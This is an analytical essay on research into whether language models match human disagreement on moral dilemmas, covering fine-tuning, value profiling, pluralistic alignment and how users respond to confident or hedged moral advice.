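Adding randomness could not have produced the gains in the forced-choice version, because random answers pull accuracy towards 50 per cent, so the models must have learned something about which patients people prefer. Before training, they chose the lighter drinker less often than people did, and training brought them closer to the human rate. They also became less likely to choose the patient with fewer dependants, in line with people. But the best language model did no better than a decision tree with access only to the same data, so its general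 knowledge seems to have added little on this task.

Accuracy is a poor test of whether a model has learned the human split, because it is highest when the model always gives the majority answer. If 70 per cent of people prefer one patient, a model that always picks that patient matches 70 per cent of individual choices, while one that picks each patient as often as people do matches only 58 per cent (0.70² + 0.30²). The study doesn't report how the trained models' probabilities compare with the share of people who chose each patient, so the forced-choice results can't show whether the models became less confident where people disagree.

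The coin-flip option provides more direct evidence. None of the four models chose to flip a coin before training, and all four did so in a substantial share of cases afterwards. But in more than 60 per cent of the cases where the models flipped a coin, the person had picked a patient, and the models failed to flip a coin in more than 75 per cent of the cases where people did. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models learned to express indecision without learning when it is appropriate.

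These percentages are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because the researchers compared each answer with that of one person. Suppose that on every pair, a quarter of people would flip the coin, and a model also flips it a quarter of the time. Its flips would coincide with a given person's only by chance, so 75 per cent of them would come where the person had chosen a patient, and the model would miss 75 per cent of the person's flips, even though it matched the population perfectly. In the earlier experiment with 14 fixed pairs, people's coin flips were in fact spread fairly evenly across the pairs.

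A better test would need many people's answers to each pair. Those answers already exist for the 14 fixed pairs, including answers with the coin option, so the researchers could run the trained models on those pairs and compare the rates directly.

Dickerson and colleagues suggest that models may need a training objective based on the distribution of human choices rather than on single decisions. But training on single decisions already pushes a model, on average, toward the human split, as the brother's case shows. A lack of examples may be a bigger obstacle than the objective, because each model made only one pass through the 3,960 choices and each person had judged a different set of pairs.

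### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Dynamic Moral Profiling changes only the model's prompt. Russo and colleagues developed it after comparing the reasons that people and models gave for their verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions of values, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. If models judge from a narrow set of values, giving them a wider set might make their verdicts more varied.

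The researchers first built a list of values. They used Value Kaleidoscope, an existing language model, to extract values from the written reasons of people and models. It produced 3,783 different expressions, many of them as specific as "emotional well-being of Michael". Software grouped these into 73 clusters, GPT-4o-mini named and tidied the clusters, and five annotators revised them. Four of the five arrived at the same final list of 60 values.

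Next, the researchers counted how often each value appeared in people's reasons across the whole dataset. They then generated a set of value frequencies for each topic from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. A higher setting of a parameter called alpha keeps these shares closer to the overall frequencies, and the researchers set it to 10. For autonomy, which has an overall share of 5.5 per cent, the standard deviation of the generated share is about 7 percentage points at that setting, compared with about 16 points with alpha at 1 and 3 points with alpha at 50.

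Finally, for each human vote on a dilemma, they sampled one value profile from the topic's frequencies. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1. They prompted the model to judge whether the behaviour was acceptable, based entirely on the profile, and to give a reason. A dilemma with 32 votes therefore received 32 profiles and 32 verdicts.

This could make the model uncertain where people disagree, even though the profiles contain no verdicts. In the brother's case, a profile that emphasises autonomy and parental responsibility might lead the model to accept the refusal, while one that emphasises family and solidarity might lead it to condemn the refusal, so the verdicts would be split. If someone steals from a child, almost any mixture of values leads to the same verdict, so the verdicts would remain nearly unanimous.

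The mean gap between the model's verdicts and the human split was 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the panel of ten models, the best method without profiles. Russo and colleagues report this as a 64.3 per cent improvement, meaning the reduction in the gap relative to the panel's gap. In the band where people were most evenly split, the gap fell from 31 points to 5.

The model's reasons also became more varied, with the ten most-mentioned values falling to 51.3 per cent of mentions. Some of this change is to be expected because the prompts supplied the values.

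Varying the prompt was not enough by itself. Profiles based on the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty, were sampled the same way and did not improve on existing methods. Personas that varied age, gender and political leaning had not helped either. The experiment lacks a control that uses profiles drawn at random from the 60 values, without regard to how often people mention them. If these worked equally well, the benefit would come from variety and not from information about people's values.

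The results for alpha make this control important. The mean gap was 18.2 points with alpha at 1, 8.0 at 10 and 14.2 at 50. Normally, changing alpha would make little difference unless the topics were very small, because researchers would combine the overall frequencies with each topic's value counts, and an alpha of 10 would carry about as much weight as ten extra mentions. Such large changes suggest that the topic frequencies were mostly random variations on the overall ones, in which case the profiles would contain little information about the topic.

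#### Overlap and sampling noise

The overall frequencies in the profiles come from every human reason in the dataset, including those given with verdicts on the test dilemmas, so the profiles overlap with the test data. This probably had little effect on the result, because a dilemma with 32 votes contributes about 0.06 per cent of the 51,776 judgements and the profiles don't include anyone's verdict.

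The choice of alpha may also have biased the result, because 10 gave the smallest gap of the five settings the researchers tried, apparently on the same dilemmas. However, they may have chosen 10 before comparing the settings, since the 2025 preprint by Russo and colleagues already used it and reported the same gap, without the comparison.

The published version adds a test on 300 more dilemmas from the same forum. The researchers had not used these dilemmas to build the list of values, so this test is better evidence than the main result. Most of the improvement remained. The gap was 11 points with profiles and 24 for the panel, a reduction of 54.2 per cent.

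Still, the main result, a gap of 8 points, is surprisingly good. Sampling noise alone would produce about the same gap for a model that predicted the true split of every dilemma. The method would thus be about as accurate as possible, although it uses only how often people mention each value.

The 5-point gap in the most divided band is even harder to explain, because noise alone should produce a gap of about 10 points there. Averaging the verdicts over many more runs would remove most of the noise that comes from the model, and a model that then answered close to 50/50 throughout the band would have a gap of about 5 points. But the model could not have answered 50/50 on every dilemma in the study, because its overall gap would then be about 25 points. If the reported figures are right, the method makes the models' uncertainty match human disagreement far more closely. An independent replication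 should report the number of runs and the shares for each dilemma.

#### One reply for one user

Because a user normally sees one reply rather than 32 verdicts, Russo and colleagues made a version that combines several profiles into a single explanation of the reasonable views. They asked 100 people to compare it with an ordinary reply on five dilemmas each. On a seven-point scale, people rated the combined reply 4.46 for reflecting several perspectives, against 4.11 for the ordinary reply, and rated the two about the same for clarity and safety.

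People preferred the combined reply overall in 51.6 per cent of comparisons. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.032), but 500 independent choices with that result would give a p-value of about 0.5. The preference figure alone therefore doesn't show that people liked the combined reply better.

### Training for coverage of many answers

Another approach is to train a model to cover the range of valid answers across many kinds of task, so it doesn't need votes on each type of dilemma. Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues have related methods for preference training, but these train the model to match the reward model's preferences, which may differ from the human split.

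Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains models on data with varied answers from more than 90 tasks, including human preferences and numerical distributions. The model learns to predict individual answers from each distribution, and can use earlier examples in the prompt to infer which distribution to match. On datasets not used in training, models trained this way often produced a wider range of valid answers and matched the target distributions better than either the base models or their instruction-trained versions.

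This differs from raising the temperature because the model has to adjust its spread to the task. It should split its answers evenly for a fair coin but concentrate them on a question where nearly everyone agrees. However, good average results across such varied tasks don't show that a model can tell a 70/30 moral dilemma from a 95/5 one. Showing that would require testing it on moral dilemmas with many votes each and reporting results at each level of consensus.

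### Confidence, placement and transfer

The three experiments on moral data differ in how well they separate lower confidence from better-placed doubt.

| Experiment | Lower average confidence? | Doubt better placed? | New dilemmas | New populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senthilkumar and colleagues | Not reported | Little evidence | Held-out items from the same collection | Not tested |
| Dickerson and colleagues | More coin flips; probabilities not reported | Unclear, with one person per answer | New pairs with the same three attributes | Not tested |
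| Russo and colleagues | Yes, on divided dilemmas | Yes, on the reported figures | 300 more from the same forum | Not tested |

Senthilkumar and colleagues could use their existing predictions to test whether fine-tuning taught the models which cases call for less certainty. They could fit a temperature to the models without fine-tuning and compare the result with the fine-tuned models at each level of consensus. If fine-tuning helped only as much as the temperature did, it would have made the models less certain without teaching them which cases people disagree about.

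All three experiments tested models on new items that closely resemble the old ones. A model that has learned how people weigh age against drinking may be unable to predict how they weigh a promise to a friend against a duty to a parent. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) argues that current training methods generalise poorly in moral reasoning because the moral meaning of a text often depends on context that the words leave implicit. The argument concerns moral reasoning in general, but a model that misses what is at stake in a dilemma is also unlikely to predict how people will divide over it.

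Transfer to a new population is a separate problem because the human split to be matched changes. A fine-tuned model would need new votes and more training. Dynamic Moral Profiling would need only new value frequencies, taken from the second population's written reasons. Researchers could test this by swapping the frequencies of two populations that judged the same dilemmas. If the values contain the relevant information, each population's own frequencies should produce a smaller gap between the model's split and that population's split than the other population's frequencies do.

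## Whether matching the overall split serves people who disagree

When groups in a population hold different views, a model can match the population as a whole but none of the groups. Suppose a town and a village of equal size judge the same act, and 90 per cent of the townspeople and 30 per cent of the villagers approve of it. Overall approval is 60 per cent. A model that gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.60 matches the whole population but is off by 0.30 for each place. Overall approval would also be 60 per cent if both places approved at that rate, or if everyone in the town and a fifth of the village did, so the overall split doesn't show how much the two places disagree.

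A single user, however, has one view and gets one answer. The table shows the percentage of the time that a model's answer would agree with the view of a randomly chosen person.

| How the model answers | Townspeople | Villagers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, "acceptable" 60% of the time | 58 | 46 | 52 |
| Always "acceptable" | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| At random, in the proportions of the user's own community | 82 | 58 | 70 |
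| Always the majority answer of the user's own community | 90 | 70 | 80 |

Matching the overall split gives the lowest average agreement of the four. Even within one community, a model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with more people than one that reproduces the split, as with predictions of the kidney choices.

### Groups, individuals and chance

A developer's country is a poor guide to which group a model will match. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared four models' responses to 472 moral choices in Chinese with the choices of 30 Chinese university students. The English-language models, ChatGPT and Gemini, came close to the students' choices, and closer than the Chinese models, Ernie and ChatGLM, which leaned towards collectivist principles and were less definite. The sample is small and the models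 are old.

Dickerson and colleagues found that evidence about an individual did little to help models predict that person's choices. They gave eight models 20 of a person's choices between kidney patients and tested them on the next 20. With a forced choice, the examples raised accuracy in four models and lowered it in four, and the average went from 58.6 to 58.4 per cent. With the option of flipping a coin, the average rose from 46.5 to 47.8 per cent, while a small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 76.1 per cent.

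In the fine-tuning experiment, a similar network trained on the pooled choices of all 132 people reached only 66.6 per cent with the coin option. The individual network also did better on forced choices, but a decision tree did no better with one person's choices than with everyone's. The comparison is rough because the two experiments tested different decisions, but it suggests that people differ most in when they decline to choose, which a model of the average person would miss.

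Random variation in a model's answers can't provide this information. Suppose half the population always favours the younger patient and half always favours the lighter drinker. When the younger patient drinks more, people split 50/50, and a model that picks at random matches that split. Over ten such pairs, however, each person follows one rule throughout, while the model has only about a one in 500 chance of doing so.

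### Reasons behind the same verdict

People who reach the same verdict may disagree about why, and a model can match their verdict while giving a reason that few of them share. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested this on 500 short items from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral judgements. The items were split equally among five areas: everyday wrongdoing, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and virtue. Seven models and three annotators from a pool of five judged each item. In the first three areas, they also chose their reasons from fixed lists.

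Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the annotators' majority verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of items. This is weak evidence about disputed questions, because the annotators rarely disagreed. Any two annotators gave the same verdict 88.1 per cent of the time, which implies that all three annotators agreed on about 82 per cent of items.

The reasons matched less closely than the verdicts. When several moral principles could be selected, the researchers divided the number that both parties chose by the number that at least one chose. When only one reason could be selected, they recorded how often the two parties chose the same one. In the table, the leading models are the three just named, and the last column covers all seven.

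| Reasons | Two annotators | Two leading models | Annotator and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Main reason, justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

Annotators didn't agree closely with one another, and their agreement with the models was only 0.03 to 0.10 lower. The leading models resemble one another much more than people do in the principles they choose, so someone who consults several of them will often get the same reasons as well as the same verdict.

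The differences between annotators and models are easier to see in the reasons they favour. In one item, a driver asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across the items on duties, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9 per cent), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0 per cent). The distinction would affect the verdict on a similar case. If the driver had borrowed the car from a friend, his excuse would still be irrelevant to the toll, but there would be no theft to condemn.

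Annotators also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle in the items on duties, and models cited it far less. The annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so other people might give different reasons. Comparing only verdicts would have missed these differences in reasons between models and annotators. Claude and Gemini agreed with the majority to almost the same degree, yet Gemini's reasons were considerably further from the annotators'. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar result for organisational decisions, where models with similar accuracy in one domain differed widely in how well their decision process matched the organisation's.

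The Reddit dilemmas, where models relied on a much narrower set of values than people did, give a larger sample of reasons. Russo and colleagues found that nine of the models' ten most common values were also in people's top ten, so the models rarely cited values that people find strange. They mostly left out the values that were less common among people. People also relied on some values more than others. Their top ten made up 35.2 per cent of mentions, compared with the 16.7 per cent expected if all 60 values were equally common.

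Russo and colleagues also measured the spread of values cited in each dilemma, on a scale from 0, where every reason cites the same value, to 1, where all values are equally common. Human reasons averaged 0.57 and model reasons 0.46, and the difference was largest where people were most divided. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because many people wrote the human reasons for each dilemma, while each model wrote all of its own. But a user who asks one of these models for advice still gets the narrower set of values.

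A stated reason shows how a model defends an answer, not necessarily how it arrived at it. Machidon and colleagues make the same distinction and treat the reasons as "expressed moral grounds". To test whether a reason influenced the verdict, a researcher could change the fact it cites. If a model condemns an act because it breaks a promise, and condemns it just as firmly when the story contains no promise, the stated reason was not decisive. A reason that did not influence the verdict is still useful to someone seeking advice, because she can assess the argument on its merits, but it is a poor basis for predicting the model's next verdict.

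### The dispute over the target

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect people with different values. It can reproduce a population's distribution of answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or present the whole range of reasonable answers. A model could also give its own credence about what is right, which the paper's scheme does not cover.

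Reproducing the population's split is most clearly useful in research, where people piloting a survey or simulating a society need answers in the right proportions. When a model gives advice, matching the split has the advantage that no developer decides which moral views to exclude. But harmful views then appear as often in the model's answers as they do in the population. If 80 per cent of a society approves of punishing children for their parents' crimes, a perfectly matched model would endorse the practice in 80 per cent of its answers to that question, and a model adjusted to a 50/50 split would still endorse it in half. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, but someone must then decide which answers are reasonable.

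Matching each user's own community would remove the error of 0.30 in both the town and the village. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model that can adopt only one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as a form of this approach, with a single user in place of the group. The main objection is that a user may not share their group's views. Three in ten villagers disagree with the village majority, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined groups invite stereotypes. Demographic personas failed to improve the match on the Reddit dilemmas, which suggests that this is a practical problem too. Another objection is moral, because the model would repeat a community's approval of something terrible to users from that community.

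Sorensen and colleagues call the third approach Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable. One advantage is that a person who is unsure what to do may learn more from the considerations on each side than from a verdict. Developers may not have to change much, because long replies often mention more than one perspective already. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas earlier work combined the outputs of several models.

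It is hard to decide where the range ends. Suppose a developer includes every answer that at least 20 per cent of people support. Disapproval of the act would then count as reasonable for the whole population, where 40 per cent disapprove, and for the village, where 70 per cent do, but not for the town, where 10 per cent do. If the range is too wide, the model treats weak positions as equal to strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that current models do this badly. Their definitions also allow an answer to count as correct if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it, so a wrong answer could count as correct when nearly everyone holds it.

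The best argument for a model that reports its own credence is that the majority can be mistaken. A person who asks whether she may do something usually wants to know whether it is right, and a good adviser would tell her if most people had it wrong. But other people's opinions are also evidence, and philosophers disagree about how much weight they deserve. Conciliationists think we should move towards the views of others who are equally well placed to judge, while defenders of the steadfast view think we may keep a well-supported belief even when such people reject it.

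Neither view implies that a credence should equal the share of votes. Someone with no prior opinion might learn that 70 of 100 people find an act acceptable. If each person judges independently and is right 60 per cent of the time, each of the 40 extra votes multiplies the odds that the act is acceptable by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The final odds are 1.5⁴⁰, about 11 million to one, so a credence of 0.70 would be far too low. If people mostly repeat what they grew up with, the 100 votes might be only as informative as seven independent votes against three, which would give odds of about five to one and a credence of 0.84. And if a common prejudice makes each person right only 40 per cent of the time, the same vote is evidence that the act is wrong.

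Advice also depends on the stakes. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that an act is harmless, and 30 per cent sure that it is a grave wrong, may have good reason not to do it. One prominent proposal in the philosophy of moral uncertainty is to weight how good or bad an act would be on each moral view by one's credence in that view. A model could therefore give "acceptable" a credence of 0.70 and still reasonably advise against the act.

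The main objection to using a model's own credence is that nobody can check it against known answers, as they can with a weather forecast. The credence also comes from texts and ratings that particular people produced, so it may reflect their prejudices. A widely used model could then repeat the same mistake to millions of people.

Developers' published guidance combines several of these approaches. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes Claude will be a wise and virtuous agent that can handle real decisions, and asks it to hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions rather than adopt a fixed framework. This is closest to reporting a credence, but on contested political and social questions Anthropic asks for professional reticence. A commentary in Lawfare objects that the constitution's core values, such as privacy and individual autonomy, are typical of Western, educated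 and wealthy democracies. If so, even well-judged uncertainty might cover only the disagreements those societies take seriously.

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI leaned more towards presenting a range of views. It asked models to describe significant views fairly and to reflect how much support each has. Neither company asks its models to choose verdicts at random in proportion to public opinion.

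### How users respond to confident and hedged answers

Most experiments on how people respond to a model's confidence use factual questions. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. Participants saw a difficult geography question and only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

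People relied on answers with emphatic openings 66 per cent of the time in English and 79 per cent in Japanese. Hedged openings reduced reliance, but less so in Japanese, where hedges are more common in ordinary speech. People also tend to rely on plain answers more than emphatic ones, so a model needn't claim certainty for people to trust it.

Merely being able to ask for advice can make people more willing to commit to an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without access to AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time. The option to ask an AI nearly eliminated these refusals, and AI advice nearly doubled people's reported confidence.

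These results may not carry over to moral advice. When a model hedges on a geography question, it means the answer may be wrong, and the user can look it up. On a moral question, "I think it's acceptable" might mean that the model is unsure, that people disagree or that the answer depends on details the user left out, and no reference work can settle the question. Researchers can also tell when people rely too much on a wrong answer about a capital city, but on a disputed moral question they can measure how far advice changes someone's mind, not whether the change was justified.

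Experiments on moral advice have varied other features of the advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice was for or against the sacrifice, with or without an argument, and attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. As the title indicates, the advice influenced people's judgements even when it gave no reasons.

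Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement with a user's reasons from agreement with her decision. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option but argued from a competing value. The third used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite option, for example by telling someone who put her friends first to skip a friend's party to avoid overextending herself.

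Participants chose to ask the adviser that shared their values but opposed their expected decision 40 per cent of the time, the one that matched both 31 per cent of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29 per cent of the time. This is some evidence against the idea that people simply want a model to agree with them. However, the researchers inferred each expected decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the "opposite" option from the start.

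The preference did not last when participants chose advisers for new tasks. The gap between the two advisers that shared their values shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the one that matched both. Participants also became more reluctant to use any adviser, declining all three in 12 per cent of cases when the task was to consult one and in 38 per cent when the adviser would act on their behalf. People with stronger value preferences declined more often when the task was to consult an adviser or have it draft a message. People are therefore not always willing to hand over a decision to an adviser that shares their values.

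All the advisers argued their case confidently, so the study can't show how people respond to an adviser who expresses doubt. No experiment seems to have given people the same moral advice in confident and hedged forms and compared the effects. Such an experiment could also include a reply that reports how people divide. It could measure whether participants change their verdict, how sure they are afterwards and whether they can explain the opposing view.

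### Reporting a split and sampling from it

If about 70% of people find the refusal in the brother's case acceptable and 30% find it unacceptable, a model that has learned this split can report it to every user. Or it can give each user one verdict at random, choosing "acceptable" about 70% of the time and "unacceptable" the rest. Only the random verdicts would score well in a test that counts verdicts, but they don't show users that anyone disagrees.

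A user would have to ask the question about 80 times to estimate the split from random answers, usually to within 10 percentage points. Two friends who each asked once would get opposite verdicts 42 per cent of the time. If users' own views also split 70/30, 42 per cent of them would get a verdict they disagreed with, and their views and circumstances would not determine which ones.

Random answers have one advantage over giving everyone the same verdict, because they keep both views in circulation. But chance then decides which view each user hears. Since even unexplained advice can influence moral judgements, some users would move towards the minority's answer and others towards the majority's, for no reason that applies to them.

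If a model states how opinion is split, every user gets the same information, and researchers can check it against a survey. Models may also be better suited to this task, because several studies found that they describe a distribution of opinion more accurately than their own answers reproduce it. A model could still give its own judgement, for example by reporting that 70 in 100 people accept the refusal and then explaining why it finds the minority's argument stronger.

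A report of how moral opinion splits has to specify whose opinion it describes. Suppose 90 per cent of the people in a town and 30 per cent of those in a nearby village approve of a practice, which makes 60 per cent of the two groups together. The combined figure is true, but it would mislead someone who lives in either place. Giving her the separate figures shows her where the disagreement lies, and she can then ask what the villagers object to.
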